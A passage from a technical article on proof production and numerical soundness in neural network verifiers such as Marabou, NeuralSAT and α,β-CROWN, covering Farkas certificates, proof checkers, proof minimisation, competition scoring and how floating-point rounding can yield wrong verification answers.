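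Marabou also uses the ReLUs to tighten bounds, and linear constraints cannot justify some of these steps. In the inactive leaf, for example, x is at most −0.5, so h2 must be 0, but no linear constraint in the table gives h2 ≤ 0. Marabou therefore records a lemma containing the new bound, the multipliers that prove the bound it came from (x ≤ −0.5), and the name of the ReLU rule that connects the two. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list. Certificates further down the tree can then use h2 ≤ 0 like any other bound.

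A run can tighten many thousands of bounds, and keeping a separate proof of each would take too much memory. If a new bound follows from linear equations alone, Marabou updates a single vector that records how the variable's current bound follows from the original bounds. Marabou can't do this for lemmas, so they accumulate during the run.

### The first proofs from Marabou

Isac and colleagues tested this method on 180 ACAS Xu queries, four properties for each of the 45 networks. Marabou returned UNSAT for 113. The checker rejected 77 of the more than 1.46 million leaves in these proofs, and it accepted every leaf for 97 of the 113 queries. Most of the other 16 had only a few rejected leaves, but one had many, perhaps because its equations were numerically difficult.

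The checker can reject a leaf even when Marabou's answer is correct, because Marabou computes its multipliers in floating-point arithmetic and rounding can invalidate the certificate. The team passed all 77 rejected leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, which showed each one to be UNSAT in under 20 seconds. Such solvers are far too slow to verify whole networks, but a leaf is much easier because the splits above it have already fixed some of the phases.

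Producing the proofs increased Marabou's running time by 5.7% on average, and checking them took less time than solving the queries. However, the team had adapted only some of Marabou's bound-tightening methods to produce proofs, and it switched off the others for the experiment. The 5.7% therefore covers the added time for recording proofs but excludes the time lost by searching with weaker bounds. Preprocessing stayed on, but the proofs do not cover it.

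Three years later, Marabou's proof mode still did not support abstract interpretation. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) lists that support as future work. These methods include DeepPoly, the bound propagation that Marabou normally runs at every search state. They are harder to support because the proof would have to justify every linear relaxation.

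### A checker with its own proof of correctness

The 2022 checker is a C++ program inside Marabou that uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could have bugs or rounding errors of its own. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2025), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues describe a second checker, written in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. This checker uses exact arithmetic, and they proved in Imandra that if it accepts a proof tree, the constraints at the root have no solution.

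Their proof works upwards from the leaves. At a leaf, a valid list of multipliers shows that the constraints have no solution. At a split, any solution of the parent must also satisfy the constraints of one of the two branches, so if neither branch has a solution, the parent has none.

The exact checker is slow. The team tested it on a vehicle-collision network with 137 ReLUs and a robot controller with 32, leaving out the 50 proofs larger than 5 megabytes. Both checkers accepted all 456 remaining proofs. The table shows average times per query.

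| Benchmark | Marabou solves the query | C++ checker | Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collision | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| Robot controller | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

Checking in Imandra took four to five times as long as solving the query, and roughly 900 to 8,000 times as long as the C++ checker. Desmartin and colleagues attribute the slowness mainly to exact arithmetic and to storing vectors as lists, which are easy to reason about but slow to search. A user could run the C++ checker during development and the Imandra checker once at the end.

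The user still has to trust Imandra and the code that reads Marabou's proof file. The theorem takes the constraints at the root of the tree as given, so it does not show that they describe the right network and property.

The most serious gap is that the Imandra checker was tested without lemmas. It can read them, but Desmartin and colleagues had not proved the ReLU rules sound, so they switched lemmas off in Marabou for these tests. They describe lemmas as key to handling larger queries. The fully verified checker has therefore been useful only on small networks so far.

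### Making the proofs smaller

A verifier that produces proofs often runs out of memory before it runs out of time. Isac and colleagues gave Marabou 16 gigabytes of memory and five hours per query on the same kind of ACAS Xu benchmark. In the original proof mode, it solved 123 of 180 queries and ran out of memory on the other 57. The average proof contained about 302,000 vectors across its leaves and lemmas, and each vector has one entry per equation.

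Many of those lemmas are unnecessary. In the two-ReLU proof, the lemma h2 ≤ 0 is true, but the certificate for the inactive leaf uses only h2 ≥ 0, so Marabou can delete the lemma without affecting the proof. The paper's first algorithm removes such lemmas automatically. Each time Marabou refutes a leaf, the algorithm finds which bounds the certificate uses, keeps the lemmas that prove them, and repeats the process for the bounds that those lemmas use. Once Marabou has finished with a branch, it deletes any unused lemmas in it.

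The second algorithm removes lemmas from certificates whose totals are further below zero than they need to be. Suppose a certificate's total is −2, and it relies on a lemma that lowered some bound from 1 to 0. Going back to the old bound raises the total by 1, to −1, which is still negative, so the certificate does not need that lemma. The algorithm tries removing the lemmas with the smallest effect first, which removes as many as possible from each certificate. A variant starts with lemmas that depend on many others, because removing them may make those others unnecessary too.

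The table gives averages before and after minimisation with this variant, over the queries that all versions solved.

| Benchmark | Vectors per proof | Solving time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 53,145 | 266 → 288 s | 66 → 8 s |
| cersyve (control systems) | 163,592 → 51,493 | 87 → 105 s | 14 → 3 s |
| CORA (digit classifier) | 49,202 → 11,550 | 1,278 → 1,406 s | 1,633 → 365 s |
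| Wine classifier | 55,343 → 34,847 | 61 → 60 s | 2.7 → 1.9 s |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 → 8,027 | 0.55 → 0.59 s | 0.32 → 0.11 s |
| safeNLP | 55,067 → 10,063 | 15 → 16 s | 5.9 → 1.0 s |

Minimisation shrank the proofs by 37% to 82%. On the digit classifier, checking a proof took longer than finding it before minimisation, but less time afterwards.

Most of the gain came from deleting unused lemmas. With only that step, Marabou solved 151 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries, timed out on the other 29, and never ran out of memory. The variant in the table solved 140, timed out on 20, and ran out of memory on the other 20.

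These results also show that producing proofs slows Marabou by far more than 5.7%. In the 2023 competition, without proofs, it solved 181 of 186 ACAS Xu queries, so it must have solved at least 175 of the 180 that check four properties on all 45 networks. It had 116 seconds per query on 64 threads, or at most about two hours of processor time. With proofs, it had five hours per query on one processor and solved 151 of the 180. The two versions differ in other ways, but a likely cause of the gap is that proof mode cannot use the same bound propagation.

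Besides the robot and wine networks, the study used all four competition benchmarks on which proof-producing Marabou scaled reasonably well, though one of the four was only part of a full benchmark.

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* proposes a way to produce proofs for larger networks. The verifier first builds a simpler network, called an abstraction, that covers every behaviour of the original and possibly some that the original lacks. An existing tool such as Marabou proves the property for the simpler network, and a second proof shows that the abstraction covers the original. The paper introduces the first method for producing that second proof and describes the work as preliminary.

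### Multipliers from bound propagation

Like the simplex method, bound propagation can produce Farkas certificates. It combines linear constraints with nonnegative multipliers, although the tools don't usually describe it that way.

Suppose the backward pass is computing an upper bound on y and reaches a ReLU, h = ReLU(z), with coefficient c. If c is positive, the pass replaces h by the upper side of the triangle, which gives that inequality the multiplier c. If c is negative and the lower line has slope a, the pass gives h ≥ 0 the multiplier (1 − a)|c| and h ≥ z the multiplier a|c|. The β values are the multipliers for the split conditions. At the end, the coefficient left on each input becomes the multiplier for one of that input's bounds.

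In the active leaf of the two-ReLU proof, h2 has coefficient −2 and the best slope is 0.5, so both lower inequalities get the multiplier 1. In the inactive leaf, the best slope is 0, and the multipliers are 2 and 0. These are the numbers in the first table. A bound-propagation tool that wrote out its slopes and coefficients would produce the same certificate.

The difficulty is that the proof must also justify the ranges. The upper side of a triangle is valid only if z stays between l and u, and each of these two numbers needs its own list of multipliers, much like one of Marabou's lemmas. A network with 10,000 unstable ReLUs would need 20,000 such lists, each with up to 10,000 slopes. α,β-CROWN computes most of its ranges only once, at the start of the search, so the proof could store them once and refer to them at every leaf. The two leaves in the example don't need their ranges justified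 because neither uses the upper side of a triangle.

Rounding does less damage to multipliers than one might expect. Suppose the tool stores the slope in the active leaf as 0.4999 instead of 0.5. The x terms no longer cancel, and the bound becomes

y ≤ x + 0.5 − 2·(0.4999x) = 0.5 + 0.0002x ≤ 0.5002

The new slope is still between 0 and 1, so the inequality is true. It is slightly weaker, and the proof now also uses the input bound x ≤ 1, but it still contradicts y ≥ 0.6. A checker with exact arithmetic can therefore accept multipliers that a GPU computed in low precision. Rounding cannot make the checker accept a false proof, but it can make a proof fail. If the violation had been y ≥ 0.5001, for example, the rounded slope would not have given a contradiction, and the verifier would have had to repair the certificate or split again.

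### Proofs from NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN

In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025) had both GPU tools produce proofs without storing any multipliers. Their format, APTP (activation pattern tree proof), records only how the verifier split the query. An APTP file is readable text that declares the variables, gives the constraints on the inputs and outputs, and lists the leaves. The weights stay in the network file. For the two-ReLU network, the list would have two entries, one where the input of h1 is negative and one where it is at least 0. A branch-and-bound verifier already tracks these splits, so recording them takes little extra work.

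The checker, APTPchecker, has to do more work. It first confirms that the leaves form a complete tree, then encodes the network and the violation as a MILP. For each leaf, it fixes the listed phases and uses Gurobi to check whether a solution exists. If Gurobi finds no solution at any leaf, the checker certifies the proof. ReLUs whose phases are not fixed at a leaf keep their 0-or-1 switches, so Gurobi may have to search further. In the two-ReLU proof, for instance, h2 is undecided at both leaves.

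To save time, the checker looks for stable ReLUs, which need no switch, and checks leaves in parallel. It can also test a node higher in the tree. If Gurobi refutes that node, the checker can skip all the leaves below it.

The experiment used 400 true robustness properties of 16 networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for solving, writing the proof and checking it. It ran on a machine with a 64-core processor and a GPU.

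| Networks | Properties | NeuralSAT with APTPchecker | Marabou with its own checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 200 | 186 | 69 |
| Convolutional | 200 | 177 | 1 |

This comparison partly reflects solving speed, since a proof counts only if the verifier finds it in time, and NeuralSAT is faster than Marabou on such networks. The benchmark also leaves out ACAS Xu, the main test case for Marabou's proofs, because verifiers can solve those queries without splitting any ReLUs. Even so, a GPU tool produced checkable proofs for 91% of the benchmark's properties, on networks with up to 3,920 ReLUs.

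α,β-CROWN also produced proofs in this format. Across two configurations of each tool, APTPchecker certified between 93.7% and 99.4% of the proofs it received. In the best configurations, the median proof had 36 parts for NeuralSAT and 180 for α,β-CROWN, but α,β-CROWN's parts left fewer ReLUs undecided. The tool that splits more during the search therefore leaves less for the checker to do at each leaf.

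APTPchecker solves every leaf again, so the format needs no special rules for the methods the verifier used to refute a leaf, such as tuned slopes, cutting planes or clipping. The checker also builds its constraints from the original network file, so a mistake in the verifier's preprocessing should not get through, a protection that Marabou's proofs lack. However, APTP is designed for splits on ReLUs, whereas α,β-CROWN splits the input region on networks such as those of ACAS Xu. The Imandra checker accepts splits on a single input.

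The main weakness of APTPchecker is its reliance on Gurobi. The checker has only about 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 for each of the two verifiers, but Gurobi is a large commercial program that uses floating-point arithmetic. Duong and colleagues acknowledge that their correctness argument assumes a correct solver, and they suggest using several solvers to guard against errors. They also checked the core algorithm with an automated analysis tool, which found no errors up to a limited depth. Their format protects well against bugs in the verifier, but less well against numerical errors than an exact check of Farkas certificates does.

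Simplex-based solvers are therefore not the only ones that can produce proofs. Marabou's remaining advantage is that its proofs let the checker confirm each leaf by simple addition, without calling a solver. Nothing in α,β-CROWN's method rules out such proofs, but producing them would take additional engineering.

### If the competition required proofs

Ladner and colleagues write that, as research on proof generation grows, a longer-term goal for VNN-COMP is to require tools to prove their UNSAT answers. The current rules allow UNSAT answers without proof. SobolBox, a 2026 entry, samples inputs, searches for the largest and smallest outputs, and answers UNSAT if no violation lies in the range it has found. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound, and the competition credited it with 204 of them.

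A proof requirement would remove all such credit. It would also have exposed Marabou's 200 unreliable answers on the vision transformers in 2023. But α,β-CROWN would have lost its 79 answers on the same benchmark, because neither Marabou's proofs nor APTP covers the softmax function. APTPchecker supports only networks made of fully connected or convolutional layers with ReLUs, and only about half of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 consist entirely of such networks. The organisers would have to exempt the rest, or accept that nobody could score on them until proof methods cover those networks.

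The organisers would also have to decide how much time to allow for checking and what counts as a proof. If a second run through Gurobi were enough, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT could already take part. If they required certificates that a program can check exactly, Marabou would have an initial advantage, but only on small networks.

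## Exact reasoning and numerical error

Marabou's developers present exactness as a strength of the simplex method. In this field "exact" has three meanings, and a tool can be exact in one sense without the others:

- Complete search: given enough time, the verifier settles every query in its class.
- Exact arithmetic: the verifier computes with fractions of whole numbers (rational numbers) and never rounds.
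- Faithfulness to the deployed network: the answer holds for the program that actually runs, which rounds after almost every operation.

Marabou, Gurobi-based MILP verifiers, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT all offer complete search on ReLU networks, but none offers exact arithmetic. All four analyze an ideal network that computes with real numbers.

Marabou's simplex engine and Gurobi both use floating-point arithmetic. In their work on proof production, Isac and colleagues note that general SMT solvers typically use sound arithmetic, unlike neural network verifiers. They warn that repeated operations on floating-point equations could make a verifier unsound. Rounding errors probably explain the certificates that their checker rejected.

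α,β-CROWN runs in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point, according to Ladner and colleagues. It relies on PyTorch, whose operations normally round to the nearest representable number. A true lower bound just below zero can therefore come out just above it, and the verifier would then report a false UNSAT. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, count earlier versions of this method among those that bound the real-valued output correctly despite rounding, but the α,β-CROWN team's own competition entry makes no such claim.

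PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness, which requires precautions such as rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. In 2026 they limited the claim to CPUs. PyRAT moved to a GPU machine that year, so its 2026 score may come partly from runs without this protection.

### How a tolerance can hide a counterexample

Rounding leaves a small error in almost every number a linear solver computes, so the solver can't reliably test whether a value is exactly zero. Instead, it treats differences smaller than a tolerance, often one millionth, as zero.

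The two-ReLU network introduced earlier has a maximum output of exactly 0.5, at x = 0, so a query for an input with y ≥ 0.4999995 is SAT. A MILP verifier that minimises 0.4999995 − y gets −0.0000005, which is within the tolerance. If the verifier reports SAT only when the minimum is negative by more than the tolerance, it returns UNSAT and misses the counterexample.

A feasibility check can make the opposite error and report a false SAT. For y ≥ 0.5000005 the correct answer is UNSAT, but a solver that tolerates violations of up to a millionth accepts x = 0. The user can catch this error by running the network on x = 0, but can't catch a false UNSAT this way. Bunel and colleagues avoided false counterexamples by stopping only at a clearly negative value, but this carries a small risk of false proofs.

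An error of a millionth in the output rarely matters in practice. The danger is that later steps magnify it. In the simplex rules that Isac and colleagues set out, each pivot divides one equation by the coefficient of the variable it brings in, then substitutes the result into the other equations. Suppose that after many pivots the solver has

s = 0.0000005·t − 0.001,  with s ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t ≤ 10,000

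These constraints have a solution, since t = 10,000 gives s = 0.004. But the coefficient of t is below one millionth, and the solver cannot distinguish it from rounding error. If the solver treats it as zero, it computes s = −0.001 and reports UNSAT, even though s can reach 0.004, thousands of times the tolerance.

If the solver keeps the coefficient and pivots on it, the equation becomes

t = 2,000,000·s + 2,000

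Any earlier error in the constant 0.001 is also multiplied by two million, so an error of one trillionth becomes two millionths. The substitution then spreads it to the other equations. Solvers limit these errors by choosing larger coefficients as pivots when possible and by occasionally rebuilding their equations from the originals.

Large constants in a MILP encoding are another source of error, because floating-point numbers lie further apart as they get larger. Near 10 billion, 64-bit numbers are about 0.000002 apart. If an encoding uses 10 billion as its constant M, and the solver adds M to a value and later subtracts it, the result can be wrong by about a millionth, which is more than the margin of 0.0000005 in the first query. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near 16 million are already 1 apart.

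### Complete verifiers that gave wrong answers

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used floating-point errors to attack verifiers. They searched for counterexamples to a complete verifier's robustness claims about a pretrained network. They also designed the structure and weights of networks to make an incomplete verifier give wrong results. To prevent such attacks, they say, a verifier must model rounding accurately or conservatively, both in its own calculations and in the network's.

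Szász and colleagues describe a 2021 attack by Zombori and colleagues that exploited numerical errors inside a MILP solver. Exact arithmetic would have stopped that attack. Their own attack works even against a verifier that never rounds, because it exploits the difference between the ideal network and the deployed one. It relies on sums such as

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

Adding 1 to a large number and then subtracting that number should give 1. 64-bit arithmetic can return this exact answer when 32-bit arithmetic returns 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding in the addition. An attacker can build this sum into a network as a switch, so that the network behaves well at one precision and swaps its classes at another. A verifier that computes the exact answer does not detect the swap.

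A network can also be built so that its output depends on the order of operations. With 64-bit floating-point numbers and rounding down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues used networks of this kind to mislead every verifier they tested, and they know of no method that is sound when the order can vary.

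Building these networks requires an attacker who chooses the weights and knows where the network will run. An honestly trained network is unlikely to contain such a switch, but it can still have inputs so close to a decision boundary that rounding changes the output class. Szász and colleagues cite a 2025 study that produced adversarial inputs just by reordering operations.

A verifier could allow for every possible order by using a textbook bound. When a program adds n numbers, the total rounding error is at most about

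(n − 1) · r · (sum of the absolute values)

where r is about 0.00000006 for 32-bit numbers. For the sum with 2²⁴, the bound is about 4, so a verifier that used it would not trust the answer. But the bound is very cautious. For a unit that adds 1,000 terms of size 1, it allows an error of 0.06, far more than usually occurs. Over many layers these allowances would grow until the verifier could prove very little. This helps explain why Szász and colleagues expect sound verification of deployed networks to take much more computation.

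### SoundnessBench: counterexamples that attacks miss

The α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench to expose false UNSAT answers. The team built counterexamples into some of the queries and made these counterexamples hard for standard attacks to find. The benchmark has 60 queries on two synthetic image networks, one of them residual, with about 12,000 inputs. The networks use only common layer types, so tools should be able to read them correctly. The time limit averages 150 seconds per query.

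The table gives the 2026 results.

| Tool | Properties proved | Violations found | Penalties | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 100 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 83.0 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 39.6 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 26.4 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 26.4 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 0 |

Five tools each proved 14 properties and no tool proved more, which suggests that the other 46 queries all have counterexamples. These are hard to find, and SuperSimple, which uses a standard gradient attack, found none.

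α,β-CROWN solved 59 queries and received a penalty on the last one. The penalty reduced its points from 590 to 440, so Vibecheck came first with only 53 solved. NeuralSAT's eight penalties cost it 1,200 points and left it with a score of 0.

Ladner and colleagues don't give the cause of each penalty, and some may be for missing counterexamples, so the total is not a count of rounding errors. An UNSAT answer on a query with a hidden counterexample could come from either rounding or an ordinary programming mistake, and the answer would look the same. The organisers plan to explore scoring such benchmarks against the known answers. Marabou did not enter, so these results don't measure its reliability.

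### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

Running the network on a counterexample does not always settle a dispute as intended, because machines can round differently. Kaulen and colleagues report that in the 2025 competition the same input could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. The organisers had not seen this in earlier years.

The organisers therefore scored the 2025 contest twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting inputs that missed a violation by up to a millionth. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that the choice only swapped fifth and sixth place. It had a larger effect on the error counts:

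| Tool | Errors, no tolerance | Errors, tolerance of a millionth |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

The tolerance's only effect was to turn 433 UNSAT answers into errors, and no tool gained any SAT answers. SobolBox, which relies on sampling, gave 382 of those UNSAT answers, so the strict scoring had probably accepted many wrong answers. But the tolerance can also cause a correct proof to be scored as an error. PyRAT ran on a CPU that year with its protection against rounding, and its two extra errors may have been correct for the original query.

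In 2026 the organisers adopted a compromise. They run each submitted input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks, on the CPU of the machine the team chose. The input must lie inside the allowed region, with no tolerance. If the output meets the violation condition exactly, the tool earns its points and any tool that answered UNSAT receives a penalty. If the output misses the condition by at most 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but its counterexample doesn't count against tools that answered UNSAT.

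For the two-ReLU network, the correct answer to the query y ≥ 0.50005 is UNSAT. The output at x = 0 is 0.5, which misses the threshold by 0.00005. This is close enough that a tool submitting x = 0 earns 10 points for SAT. A tool that proves UNSAT also earns 10 points.

The rule protects correct proofs and stops tools from obtaining counterexamples from slightly outside the input region. It doesn't determine the network's true output, because ONNX Runtime also rounds. Ladner and colleagues accept that the category of an input very close to the boundary may still depend on the details of execution.

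### Verifying the program that runs

A verifier can also check the code that implements the network. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on networks written in C in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. Such tools apply the rules of floating-point arithmetic to each operation, which is the third kind of exactness.

One of their examples is SoftSign, an alternative to the more expensive sigmoid function:

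SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1)

In real arithmetic, SoftSign(x) = x / (1 + |x|) never decreases as x increases. In 32-bit arithmetic, SoftSign(15) is 0.9375, but an input about 0.000003 larger gives 0.93749994. This happens because 32-bit numbers just above 16 are about 0.000002 apart, so the program has to round the denominator, and here it rounds up by enough to make the fraction smaller. A verifier that works with real numbers would therefore prove that SoftSign never decreases, even though the code violates that property.

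The NeuroCodeBench 2.0 benchmark contains 912 programs, from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Manino and colleagues knew the correct answers in advance because they had either built each program to have a known answer or tested every case. On average, the verifiers answered 11% of the queries correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no verdict on the rest, so more than a fifth of their verdicts were wrong. The verifiers could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

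Part of the difficulty is that a C program calls functions such as tanh from a library, and the result depends on the library. Manino and colleagues supplied explicit code for these functions, but this made little difference. Results on the benchmark have generally improved since an earlier version of it appeared in 2023, and the main software-verification competition has included the benchmark since the 2026 edition.

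These tools are still far from handling the networks that α,β-CROWN verifies, which can have millions of parameters. Other researchers are instead trying to account for rounding in the specialised methods. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) does this for certificates based on how fast a network's output can change, and it cites work on a floating-point version of MILP verification. Szász and colleagues suggest another option, which is to run the network in fixed-point arithmetic. This bounds the rounding error and makes a sound proof about the deployed network possible.

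### Exactness as a reason to choose an SMT solver

The case for the simplex method holds in theory if the method uses rational numbers, as general SMT solvers such as cvc5 do. But rational arithmetic can be slow because the fractions grow. Adding 1/3 and 1/7 gives 10/21, and over thousands of pivots the numerators and denominators can reach hundreds of digits. This is a good reason to use floating point, as Marabou does.

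Like the GPU verifiers, the released version of Marabou therefore combines a complete search with rounded arithmetic. The competition results also don't suggest that solving linear programs leads to fewer errors. On the regular track in 2026, α,β-CROWN had one penalty and 3,164 correct answers, while nnenum, which relies on linear programs, had 58 penalties and 1,378 correct answers. Marabou had 403 penalties in 2024. Faulty output files may explain many of these penalties, so the figures can't rank the methods by numerical accuracy.

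Marabou can check selected steps exactly after a fast, inexact search. In the proof experiment, re-solving the 77 rejected leaves with cvc5 took at most 26 minutes in total. At the same rate, re-solving all 1.46 million leaves could have taken up to 338 days, although most are probably easier than those 77. An intermediate option is to check every certificate with the exact Imandra checker, which takes four to five times the solving time on small networks.

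The first check in that experiment used floating point, so re-solving only the leaves that fail it does not give a fully exact proof. It does catch most of the likely numerical errors with little extra computation. A GPU verifier that output its multipliers could use the same approach. The proof covers only the network evaluated in exact arithmetic, whichever tool supplies it, so a user who needs a guarantee about the deployed network still has to account for that network's rounding errors.
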